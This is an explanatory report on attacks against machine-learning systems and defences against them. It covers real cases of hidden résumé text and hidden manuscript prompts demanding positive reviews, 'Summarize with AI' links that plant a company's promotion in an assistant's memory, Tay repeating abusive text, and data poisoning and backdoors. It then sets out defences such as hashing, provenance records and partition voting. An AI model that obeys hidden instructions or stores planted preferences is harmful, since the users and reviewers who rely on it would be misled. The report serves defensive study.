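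Step-by-step reasoning did better, but the model was also right more often in that format (80% of cases, compared with 65% for the first diagnosis on the list). Spitzer and colleagues found no significant benefit when they looked only at cases where the formats were equally right or equally wrong. That comparison excluded many cases where an explanation could have mattered, so it doesn't settle the question either.

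In a study of skin conditions published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, explanations made people without medical training rely more on the AI, whether it was right or wrong. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the AI was right, a language model's explanation raised their accuracy by 13.4%, more than the prediction alone did. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy by 14.6% when they saw only the prediction and by 21.1% when a language model also explained it. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* adds that these participants found vague explanations more convincing.

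Primary care physicians in the same study resisted wrong advice. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and 25.8% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Their resistance is hard to reconcile with the mammogram and ChatGPT results, and suggests that how strong automation bias is depends heavily on the task.

None of these explanations came from an attacker. Someone who can change a model's answer through hidden instructions can often change the reasons it gives too. In the medical chatbot experiments, some of the instructions cited invented studies, which would give a doctor false reasons to agree.

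### What human review needs

A reviewer needs evidence untouched by the attacker. A loan officer who reads a model's summary of an applicant's letter is still relying on the model, but could phone the employer to check it. For a scan, the evidence could be a valid signature, a blood test or a second scan. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that people in the *Nature Medicine* study relied more on the AI if they saw its explanation before making their own assessment. Asking doctors to write down a diagnosis before they see the model's would at least give them something to compare it with.

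But *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions. The experiments were much simpler than real practice, with physicians choosing only whether to give a treatment.

Checking also takes time, especially when the output is hard to verify. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to a system when its answers are harder to check independently. Mirsky's radiologists spent about ten minutes on each scan, but this helped little because the file contained almost nothing that could expose the fraud. At the same pace, a lender would need about 1,667 hours, or more than 200 eight-hour days, to review 10,000 applications.

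The lender would have to choose which ones to review. If it picked only those with uncertain scores, confident errors would escape. A random 5% sample would include a particular forged application only 5% of the time, but if there were 20 forgeries, the chance of including at least one would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Some random checks are therefore worth having against an attacker who repeats a trick, though they offer little protection against a single large fraud.

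Showing a model's uncertainty can help reviewers decide where to spend their limited time, as the traffic light in the second ChatGPT trial seems to have done. This works only if the signal is reliable and users respond to it. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the system's diagnosis was correct and 40.0% when it was wrong. Their confidence didn't rise and fall with the system's accuracy, and the research team is now adding indicators of the model's certainty.

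Reviewers also need the power to reject a model's output, and formal permission to do so isn't enough. The physicians in the ChatGPT trials could ignore its recommendations, and the nurses could reject the advice they received, yet bad advice still affected many decisions. If a lender requires loan officers to justify disagreeing with the model but not agreeing with it, they have another reason to accept its output.

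Rejecting an AI's output can also be a mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus (a condition of the food pipe), examiners disregarded correct AI advice and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Correct advice led them to fix a wrong initial decision in only 8.3%. A hospital that responded to the danger of tampering by telling doctors to distrust every output could easily cause more errors than it prevented.

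Doctors can often wait for more evidence before they decide. A patient whose scan suggests that they need lung surgery could first have a second scan on a machine whose images the attacker can't reach. That would require another appointment and some extra radiation, and in a real emergency there might not be time.

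## What have attackers done outside the laboratory?

Attackers have hidden keywords in résumés, told language models to praise research papers, planted advertisements in chatbots' memories and flooded the web with propaganda. Most of these attacks took little skill, and few led to confirmed harm. The cleverest attacks on record, including those on commercial security products and cars, were mostly demonstrations by researchers.

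### Early attacks and demonstrations

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users, who can mark a message as spam or as legitimate. Google disclosed in 2018 that spammers had abused this by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as legitimate, in at least four large campaigns between late 2017 and early 2018.

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Within hours, users had it posting racist and anti-Semitic messages. Microsoft withdrew it within a day and blamed a coordinated attack. Some of the worst posts involved no learning, because Tay would copy whatever a user typed after "repeat after me".

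In 2019, researchers disclosed the two best-known bypasses of commercial security products. The Australian company Skylight Cyber added strings of text from a popular video game to malicious programs, and an antivirus product from Cylance then rated most of them as safe. Will Pearce and Nick Landers noticed that Proofpoint's email filter wrote its scores into message headers. They collected these scores, trained a substitute model on them and used it to find words that would improve a message's score.

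| Case | Design choice exploited | Data altered | Output and decision | Documented harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail, 2017–18 (spammers) | The filter learns from users' reports | Labels on reported emails | Spam scored as legitimate, so that it reaches the inbox | No known figure |
| Tay, 2016 (Twitter users) | The chatbot learned from strangers and copied them | Messages to the chatbot | Abusive text, posted automatically | Abusive posts; product withdrawn |
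| Cylance, 2019 (researchers) | The model put great weight on signs of a trusted program | Text added to malicious files | Malware rated safe, so that it can run | None, a demonstration |
| Proofpoint, 2019 (researchers) | Outsiders could see the scores | Wording of emails | Unwanted email scored as safe, so that it is delivered | None, a demonstration |

Researchers have also attacked real cars, though the two cases described here involved no criminals or victims. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, describes how a team from the Chinese company Tencent used small stickers on the road to make a Tesla's autopilot move into the oncoming lane. Researchers at the security company McAfee put stickers on speed-limit signs and made a car accelerate to 85 mph in a 35 mph zone.

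### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that attackers seldom use the methods that researchers study most. Many of those methods rely on gradients, which take skill to compute and require either the model's weights or a good substitute. The team tried to check a remark by industry participants at a 2022 research seminar that "real attackers guess".

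Researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning model to detect phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the model could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples, and experts had to sort them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that attackers have known for decades.

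However, the sample could easily have missed gradient attacks, because it contained only pages that left the model uncertain. Gradient attacks often produce confident errors, which would not have reached the experts. The researchers admit that they can't yet prove their claim.

Their argument also rests on attackers choosing the method that works for the least money and effort. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they couldn't see, using as few test queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the team in third place needed 608, and both relied on what they already knew about phishing. But the third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so the number of queries was a poor measure of the work involved. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning systems at four leading security conferences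 between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave any cost in money, and none counted people's time.

Real systems also make gradients harder to use. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the first ones block the bulk probing that many published attacks need. Its final output combines the layers and arrives with a delay, so a spammer can't easily tell which change worked. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders can't freely query network intrusion detectors either, and that the features these detectors measure depend on one another, which limits what an attacker can change.

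### Invisible keywords in job applications

Researchers' best measurements of attacks in real use come from résumé screening. Screening software usually reads text extracted from a file, which can include words a recruiter can't see because they are white, tiny or off the page. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for such text in 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ.

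One of their detectors flags text smaller than about 4 points or too close in colour to its background. It measures closeness from the colours' red, green and blue values, which run from 0 to 255:

distance = √[(r₁ − r₂)² + (g₁ − g₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²]

The first detector treats text as suspicious if the distance between its colour and the background colour is below 15. Very pale grey text (250, 250, 250) on a white page (255, 255, 255) has a distance of about 8.7, so the detector would flag it. A language model then classifies the text as either deliberately hidden or a formatting error. A second detector compares a picture of each page with the text extracted from that page.

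About 1% of the résumés, or roughly 2,000, contained deliberately hidden text. In more than 90% of those, the hidden text included no instructions, only material such as lists of skills or invented experience. This works more like the innocent words that spammers added to their emails in 2004, though Zhang and colleagues count it as prompt injection. Training a model to ignore instructions in documents wouldn't stop it. According to *ResumeShield* (2026), false qualifications can work more reliably than instructions because many systems sort a résumé into fields before scoring it. A false skill fits into one of those fields, but an instruction may not.

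Other estimates of how common the trick is vary widely. The Independent reports that the hiring platform Greenhouse found it in 1% of applications, while the staffing company ManpowerGroup found hidden text in roughly 10% of the résumés it scanned with a new AI system. In a Greenhouse survey, 41% of American job seekers admitted to using hidden prompts or text, according to Fortune (2025). Part of the gap could arise because the survey counted people who had tried the trick rather than documents that contained it, but the gap is so large that some respondents may have misunderstood the question.

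*Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), an article from Duke University, reports that the number of résumés with hidden text rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. But the study itself found that their share of all résumés peaked in 2024 and then fell slightly, while the total kept growing because hireEZ received more résumés.

Nobody knows how many of these applicants gained an interview. The researchers didn't test this, for ethical reasons, and people make all of hireEZ's final screening decisions. Some applicants may not have known about the text, because they had used a template that contained it. A ManpowerGroup executive quoted by Fortune (2024) said that the trick works, though the magazine warned that it isn't foolproof. Recruiters cited in Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won't Fool Hiring Algorithms* said that it doesn't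 influence the software or the people using it. If the trick works, it harms honest applicants by pushing them down the list, and they would have no way of finding out.

Hidden self-promotion may also stop working as more applicants use it. *ResumeShield* describes controlled experiments in which it improved an applicant's ranking when candidates were similar and few of them cheated, but the benefit collapsed once cheating was widespread.

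### Orders to praise a research paper

Some academics paste the papers they are reviewing into a chatbot and ask it for a review. Authors have exploited this by hiding instructions in their manuscripts. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported 17 such papers, whose lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries.

*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) found 18 manuscripts containing hidden prompts. Ten of the prompts demanded a positive review, three told the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three gave a detailed outline of strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Seven of the manuscripts used identical sentences, which suggests that their authors had copied the trick from one another.

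One author defended the text as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin points out that a genuine trap would not need to help the author. It could, for example, tell the model to review a different paper.

It is unclear whether the instructions affected any decision on a paper. *PhantomLint* (2025) reports that the organisers of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, found similar text in papers they had accepted for 2025, but those papers might have been accepted anyway. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of the real prompts on a language model. The model's review included negative points even though the prompt asked it to leave them out, and the model rated the paper very highly even without the prompt. In Lin's tests, hidden prompts had no effect when the reviewer explicitly asked for criticism. Laboratory attacks have been much more effective, and Lin cites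 one that raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99.

The best evidence that hidden text can affect real reviews comes from conference organisers. For its 2026 conference, ICML hid instructions in submitted papers to catch reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) explains that the text would subtly influence any review that a model helped to write. The hidden text exposed hundreds of reviewers, according to The Transmitter, and ICML rejected just under 500 papers for policy violations, about 2% of all submissions.

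Hidden instructions changed what models wrote in hundreds of real reviews, and the organisers based decisions on those changes. But making a subtle change to a review is much easier than turning a rejection into an acceptance.

### Advertisements in an assistant's memory

Many chatbots let a link open a conversation with a request already typed in, and some save notes for later conversations. Microsoft (2026) found companies combining these two features to promote themselves:

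1. A reader clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website.
2. The link opens the reader's assistant with a request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source.
3. The assistant may save that as though it were the reader's own preference.
4. Weeks later, the reader asks for a recommendation, and the saved note favours the company.

Microsoft's researchers examined links sent by email over 60 days and found 50 such prompts from 31 companies. All were legitimate businesses, in fields including finance and health, and one sold security products. Free software can produce the buttons, so a company needs no technical skill to use them.

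A planted recommendation could change what someone buys or whom they believe. Microsoft gives the hypothetical example of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier, but its researchers don't identify any real person who followed such a recommendation. They also say that the effect varied between assistants and that some previously reported behaviours no longer occurred.

Google has searched the public web for instructions aimed at AI agents. Most of what it found looked like experiments or pranks by individual website owners, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Some pages contained commands to delete all the files on a visitor's computer, but Google thought these commands were unlikely to work.

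Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. That percentage is hard to interpret without the number of cases. Google found no sophisticated campaigns, but it searched for known patterns and could easily have missed a new kind of attack.

### The Pravda network and false web pages

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat false information from a page it was never trained on. Lin recounts that in March 2023 Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on a personal web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot give false information. *PhantomLint* describes a similar demonstration that month by another researcher, Riedl, who used white text on his own page.

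The largest suspected attempt to do this maliciously is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, cites an estimate that it published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. Yet one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. Some researchers therefore suspect that the articles are meant for AI systems, a tactic they call "LLM grooming". *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article by the researchers who coined the term, describes this only as a "potential intent".

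In March 2025, NewsGuard published a test of ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories from the pro-Russian Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods 33.55% of the time and gave no real answer 18.22% of the time, according to Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*. NewsGuard didn't publish results for each chatbot.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* reached a very different figure a month later. Its researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots, from two countries and with four repetitions in each:

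13 × 4 × 2 × 4 = 416 responses

Only 21 of these (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, and four of those did so to support a falsehood. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for keeping its full list of questions private, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting false claims that a chatbot had flagged as disinformation.

They think the cause is "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little. Five of their questions came from NewsGuard's report and led to 14 citations of Pravda sites. Another five closely matched obscure Pravda stories and led to 20. The remaining three, on broad claims that the press had widely debunked, produced none in 96 responses.

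An attack is still possible where there is a data void, because someone who publishes false stories on a neglected topic faces little competition from accurate text. Backdoor triggers are easy to plant for the same reason. The results are consistent with propagandists filling such gaps either deliberately or by accident. Lawfare distinguishes deliberate grooming from cases where propaganda has spread through so many fringe websites that chatbots repeat it without anyone intending it. A chatbot's answer alone usually isn't enough to tell which happened.

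*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) tested four chatbots with 300 queries in five languages. About 18% of the responses cited sources linked to the Russian state, but only two links led to the Pravda network. Such sources appeared in 11% of responses to neutral questions and 24% of responses to questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. The study concludes that nobody can tell whether grooming is happening on a large scale without more data from the companies.

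The Pravda network's publishing is well documented, and chatbots have sometimes repeated its claims in tests. None of these tests followed real users, so they can't show whether the claims changed anyone's vote or beliefs. The tests also used chatbots from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently to the same questions.

### Corrupting data in protest

Some people poison data because they object to AI companies taking it. Artists use a tool called Nightshade to subtly alter their pictures before posting them online, so that models trained on the pictures learn the wrong thing. Others upload false or corrupted text in the hope that crawlers will collect it. Both groups exploit AI companies' decision to collect web pages without permission or much checking.

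These protesters want to make scraping so unreliable that companies stop doing it. Unlike the job applicants, they don't need a particular wrong answer. The study of Poison Fountain found very little such material in Common Crawl. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports no measured effect on any commercial model, and notes that companies filter and clean their data before training. Its greater concern is the specialised models that hospitals and banks use, because those often learn from narrower datasets with fewer security checks. A protester who damaged one of those models would hurt patients or customers who had nothing to do with the scraping.

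### Why the record is thin

These cases support Apruzzese and colleagues' argument about cost. White text, copied prompts and free website buttons are all cheap, and even the Pravda network relies more on volume than on technical skill. Many of the attackers didn't even use trial and error. A job applicant, for example, never sees the software's score, so they can't improve a hidden sentence by testing it. The Proofpoint bypass, which used a substitute model, is the closest to the attacks in the research literature, but researchers carried it out.

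| Attack | What real attackers have done in these cases | Confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion with simple tricks | Disguised phishing pages, added hidden keywords to résumés | Extra work for phishing analysts; no hiring decision traced to it |
| Evasion with computed adversarial examples | Nothing confirmed | None |
| Poisoning | Sent false spam reports, taught Tay abuse, released corrupted files | Tay's abusive posts |
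| Backdoors | Nothing confirmed | None |
| Prompt injection | Hid instructions in papers, résumés, web pages and links | No wrong decision traced to it |

"None" here means that nobody has documented a case, which is weak evidence that none has happened. A successful attack often looks like an ordinary mistake, such as a bad loan, and a backdoor is even harder to notice. CSET reports that Neal Ziring, a technical director at the US National Security Agency, said research on detecting attacks was "far less mature" than research on carrying them out.

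Victims who notice an attack have reasons to keep quiet. A bank that reveals how a fraudster fooled its model may lose customers and attract imitators. Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at CSET, believes from conversations with engineers that criminals have already attacked commercial AI systems, but says that "people are very reluctant to talk" about it. Nobody can check these private conversations, so they add little to the evidence, but they suggest that the public record is incomplete.

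Researchers also tend to find the attacks that are easiest to look for. Lin searched public manuscripts for known phrases, which would have missed an author who hid instructions only in the version sent to reviewers. Studies of hidden text are likewise better at catching an amateur who copied a sentence from a video than someone who wrote a plausible lie in visible text.

Incident databases can't easily fill these gaps, because they rely heavily on news reports and mix attacks with other events. The AI Incident Database includes NewsGuard's test of chatbots, which was an experiment by researchers, and the hidden prompts discovered in manuscripts, which were a real attempt at manipulation but had no known effect on a decision. A simple count of entries would include both, along with accidents in which nobody had manipulated anything.

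Microsoft found 50 prompts from 31 companies. The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has an entry on this in its incident monitor, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), but the entry's AI-generated summary gives the number of companies as "over 50". The error seems to come from confusing the prompts with the companies.

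## What would building security in from the start have changed?

Building security in from the start would have prevented several vulnerabilities with little effort, most of them in the files, permissions and programs around a model. It would have done much less to prevent vulnerabilities that come from what models learn from their data.

### The case that AI is software

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wants manufacturers to make products "secure by design". This means treating customers' security as a core business requirement from the first idea until the product's retirement, and selling products that are safe to use without changing settings or paying extra. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, written for CISA, Lai and Spring argue that this applies to AI because AI is software. They say AI developers should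 follow the same practices as other programmers, such as giving known flaws public identifiers and including models and training data in the inventories that tell buyers what a product contains.

An attacker doesn't care how a wrong answer comes about. Someone who wants a loan could compute an adversarial example or break into the lender's server and change the score. Lai and Spring conclude that AI-specific weaknesses matter mainly when the rest of the system is secure. Smith and Ingram (2025) similarly note in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that attackers who already have access to a system often find ordinary hacking more practical than mathematical attacks.

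Smith and Ingram's best example is Pickle, a common format for sharing models. Opening a Pickle file can run any commands someone has put in it. In early 2024, more than 100 malicious models turned up on Hugging Face, a public model library. Hosts and developers added safeguards, but a year later malicious models were still exploiting the same flaw. Smith and Ingram blame a shortage of alternative formats and a community that cares more about performance than security. Neglect explains this weakness well, because a model's weights are only numbers and learning from data doesn't require a file that can run commands.

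### The case that learned behaviour is different

A programmer can write down what a payment program must do and then test the program against that description. Image-recognition models learn from examples largely because nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a stop sign or any other object. A tester therefore has no complete specification to check the model against and has to rely on more examples.

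Trying every input is impossible too. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. If an attacker can move each value by up to eight steps in either direction, it has up to 17 settings, which gives

17³⁰⁷² ≈ 10³⁷⁸⁰

versions of a single picture. Software can sometimes prove that none of them fools a network without trying them all. But Huawei points out that this problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. A successful proof also covers only small changes to that one picture.

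Repairs to a model are also less predictable than repairs to ordinary software. A parameterised query protects a database from SQL injection whatever a visitor types. But when a developer retrains a sign classifier on photographs of a malicious sticker, the model may learn to handle that sticker and still fail on a slightly different one. Retraining may also change its answers on unrelated images.

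The European standards organisation ETSI (2026) takes this side when it describes AI as a "distinct cybersecurity challenge". Lai and Spring concede that some AI-specific problems would remain after developers had adopted every standard practice, and that adversarial examples differ in practice from the malformed inputs that programmers already know how to reject. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the risk standard practices would remove, which varies from one weakness to another.

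### Fingerprints for files

Standard practice would have worked very well against attackers who buy expired domains and replace the pictures in a dataset. The remedy is a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. One widely used version, SHA-256, produces 256 bits. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches the first one's. A dataset's maintainers could use it like this:

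1. They download each picture and compute its fingerprint.
2. They publish the fingerprint beside the picture's web address and caption.
3. A developer who downloads the picture years later computes the fingerprint again.
4. If the two fingerprints differ, the developer discards the picture.

Carlini and colleagues consider cryptographic fingerprints a perfect protection against swapped pictures, provided that the maintainers compute them before any attack. SHA-256, a standard method for computing such fingerprints, was nearly two decades old when LAION-400M appeared in 2021. At 32 bytes each, fingerprints for its 408 million pictures would have taken up about 13 gigabytes, a tiny fraction of the space the pictures need. Yet only two of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined included fingerprints, and both were fairly small collections of faces.

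The main drawback of a strict check is that it discards usable data. It would have rejected roughly 45% of LAION-400M because those pictures changed in the dataset's first nine months, although most of the changes were probably harmless. A "perceptual" hash, which stays the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture, would keep more of them. But an attacker can design a malicious picture to match a perceptual hash. Older cryptographic hashes can fail too. According to *Trainwreck* (2023), an attacker may easily be able to add data to a poisoned file so that its MD5 hash matches the original's.

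*Trainwreck* recommends keeping a canonical copy of the data, which would also solve the problem of harmless changes. But copyright and privacy made it difficult for LAION-400M's maintainers to keep such a copy.

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since someone computed the hash, but not that the file was trustworthy at that time. A Wikipedia snapshot that already contained a false sentence when it was hashed would pass the check, and so would the volunteers' ten honest loans.

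*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) uses hashes, which act as fingerprints of data, to let a developer prove which data went into a model. A hash tree combines these fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one is left. If the developer publishes that last fingerprint, they need only about 20 others to show that a particular record was among a million. A bank could use this to check that a contractor had trained on the agreed loan records, but it would still have to check separately whether those records were true.

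### Records of where data came from

Google distinguishes lineage from provenance. Lineage records the datasets, each change to them, and the models that result. Provenance also covers the computers and software involved, with cryptographic signatures on the inputs and outputs. A signature shows who vouched for a file, but an honest organisation can sign data that someone else has poisoned.

These records are most useful after someone discovers an attack. Suppose a lender learns that a data supplier's March file contained invented borrowers. If its records are complete, the lender can find every model trained on that file and every later model that started from one of those models' weights. Otherwise, it has to distrust every model it has trained since March. Google recommends keeping the same records for the ratings people give a chatbot's answers, since users can poison those too.

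Even with provenance records, the lender has to retrain the affected models, which is easy for a logistic regression but could be extremely expensive for a large language model. The records also don't help if no one discovers the attack.

### A guaranteed limit on poison

If the data may contain lies that no one can identify, a developer can instead limit how much each record matters. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this by training many separate models:

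1. A simple calculation on each record decides which part of the data it belongs to. For pictures, they add up the pixel values, divide by the number of parts and use the remainder.
2. A separate model learns from each part.
3. Every model votes on a new input, and the answer with the most votes wins. A fixed order of labels settles ties.

The part each record goes into has to depend only on the record itself. If the developer assigned records to parts in turn, inserting one at the top of the list would move every later record to a different part and could change all the models. Training must also be repeatable, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model.

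An added record can then affect only one model and switch only one vote. Switching a vote takes one from the winner and gives one to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. So the answer is safe from

(winner's votes − runner-up's votes) / 2

additions or deletions, rounded down, with one subtracted from the gap first if the runner-up would win a tie.

Suppose 250 models vote 150 to 100. The attacker would have to switch 25 votes to reach a tie, so the answer survives 25 added records if the winner also wins ties, and 24 if it doesn't. Altering a record can switch two votes, because the altered version may move to a different part of the data and so affect two models. The answer therefore survives only 12 altered records. If the attacker can change only labels, a variant that ignores labels when it divides up the data restores the original limit.

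The developer doesn't need to know whether an attack has happened. If strangers added at most 24 records to the lender's data, a 150 to 100 vote means the answer would have been the same without them. This guarantee also covers backdoors planted through the data, even when the input contains the trigger. The answer can still be wrong, however, and an applicant can still lie on the form.

The guarantee lowers accuracy because each model learns from little data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results for added or deleted records. The last column gives the number of changes at which half of the test pictures were still correctly classified and guaranteed.

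| Data | Parts | Accuracy | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| German road signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| German road signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |

With 250 parts, each CIFAR-10 model learned from about 200 photographs, or 20 per class, and was right only 35% of the time on its own. Digits are so much simpler that 50 examples were enough to make a model's vote useful. The last column understates how well the 250-part version works as a defence. The figure there is for half of all pictures, and this version got only 55.65% of them right to begin with, so that half amounts to about nine-tenths of its correct answers.

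Results were far better when only the labels were in doubt and every model could learn from all the CIFAR-10 pictures. With 250 parts, accuracy was 90.33%, and the predictions for half the test pictures withstood 124 false labels. This method would suit a company that trusts its pictures but not the people it pays to label them. It wouldn't help with pictures from expired domains.

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested a defense that splits the training data into parts, trains a model on each, and has the models vote. They used 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 classes. A single model trained on all the data was right 52.53% of the time. Splitting the data into three parts reduced this to 35.92%, and 16 parts reduced it to 18.29%. Even a unanimous vote is only guaranteed to withstand changes numbering up to half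 the number of parts. The three-part version therefore lost nearly 17 percentage points of accuracy to withstand at most one added picture, and the 16-part version lost 34 to withstand at most eight. With 16 parts, training time fell from 5.3 hours to 2.9 because they used smaller models for smaller parts, but classifying the 50,000 test pictures took 119 seconds instead of 15.

In practice, an attacker usually needs more than one record to control a model, so voting can help beyond its guaranteed limit. Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor using 32 pictures that contained a black square. The backdoor worked 70% of the time on the single model and 23% of the time on the vote of 16 models. But with 128 such pictures, it worked on the vote 84% of the time.

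There may not be a much better method. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting over parts is close to the best possible protection if the developer uses the learning method that needs the fewest examples. If a task takes 1,000 honest examples to learn and the developer has 50,000, the data can be split into 50 useful parts, and the vote can protect against at most 25 changes. Only more data, or a method that learns from fewer examples, would raise that limit. The conjecture has no general proof, but newer results show the same trade-off. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) found that, on a collection of linked research papers, splitting the links into more than about 30 parts made the vote less accurate than a model that ignored links. An improved method brought accuracy back to 70–80%.

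Pretraining a large language model this way would be very hard. To guarantee protection against the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, a developer would need at least 500 parts and a unanimous vote. Splitting even the 260 billion tokens used for their largest model into 500 parts would leave about 520 million in each, less than a twentieth of what their smallest model received.

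In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) apply voting to the smaller datasets that developers use after pretraining, with models voting on each token. They observe that most changes of wording do no harm, so a developer may care only about preventing a particular bad answer. Suppose 250 models give one harmless word 150 votes, another harmless word 90, and a dangerous word 10. Switching 30 or 31 votes, depending on how ties are broken, could replace the first word with the second. To make the dangerous word win, the attacker would have to switch at least 74 votes, taking them from both harmless words to leave totals of 84, 83 and 83.

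With this method, Ghitu and Wicker could guarantee some of an agent's tool calls against changes to as much as 0.5% of the training data. In tests with real backdoors, voting cut the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. But every model has to process each prompt, and Ghitu and Wicker say the resulting delay remains an open problem.

Part of this defence was known in the 1990s, when statisticians knew that averaging the votes of several models improves accuracy. In 2011 Biggio and others proposed such averaging as a defence against poisoning. But those models shared training records. One recommendation was to give each model half the data, which maximises accuracy but lets a single false record affect half the models. Designing the vote for security required dividing the data differently and accepting more mistakes.

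### Limiting the damage when a model is wrong

A developer doesn't need to understand a model's weights to limit what its output can do. Under the principle of least privilege, which computer-security researchers described in the 1970s, each part of a system should have only the permissions it needs. Google applies this by giving each training job access only to the data it needs, so an attacker who takes over one job can't poison the data for others.

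A lender could let its model approve loans of up to $5,000 and send larger applications to a loan officer. Twenty forged approvals would then cost the lender at most $100,000, compared with $800,000 if there were no limit and each loan were for $40,000. Honest applicants who want larger loans would have to wait for the officer.

Huawei recommends that the model only advise a separate decision program, which accepts authorised suggestions and rejects the rest. For the warfarin model, that program could refuse to change a patient's dose by more than 10% without a doctor's approval. The 75% change that Jagielski and colleagues caused for half of the patients would be far outside the limit, however the attacker had achieved it. But suppose the program responded by making the largest permitted increase every week. A dose of 30 mg would grow to

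30 × 1.1⁶ ≈ 53 mg

in six weeks, which is more than the attacker wanted. The program would also need a limit on the total change, or an independent check such as a blood test that shows how quickly the patient's blood clots.

A self-driving car needs independent checks too. A second camera would record the same stickers on a stop sign, but a map showing a stop sign at the junction wouldn't be affected by them. The map can be out of date, and then the car has to choose which source to use. Huawei also proposes using several models for critical decisions, though attacks that transfer between models weaken this protection.

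Safe failure means choosing in advance what happens when a system is unsure or seems to be under attack. Huawei gives the example of a medical system that tells the patient to consult a doctor instead of guessing at a dose. For driving, it suggests falling back to fixed rules or manual control. These fallbacks don't catch errors that the system makes with high confidence. The safe choice also depends on the situation, since a lender can delay a loan but a car on a motorway can't safely stop in its lane.

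Attackers can also trigger the fallback on purpose. If a lender's staff can review 50 doubtful applications a day, someone who submits 500 can delay honest applicants or pressure the staff into approving applications with little checking. The lender would need to limit how many applications it accepts from one person or address.

### Which remedies were available?

The table compares weaknesses by whether designers could have used a remedy when they built the systems.

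| Weakness | Remedy available at the time? | Main cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model files that run commands | Yes, a format that holds only data | Older files may stop working | Backdoors in the weights |
| Swapped pictures in a dataset | Yes, cryptographic hashes | Loss of harmlessly altered pictures | Data that was false from the start |
| False training records | Partly; robust statistics existed, but voting with a guarantee came in 2020 | Large losses of accuracy on hard tasks | Attacks above the limit |
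| Small changes to pictures | Only in part; adversarial training for deep networks came after 2013 | Computing power, data and some accuracy | About a quarter of attacked test pictures, and other kinds of change |
| Instructions hidden in text | Yes around the model, but not inside it | Fewer completed tasks | False content in the answers |
| Excessive permissions | Yes, least privilege | Delay and inconvenience | Harm within the permitted limits |

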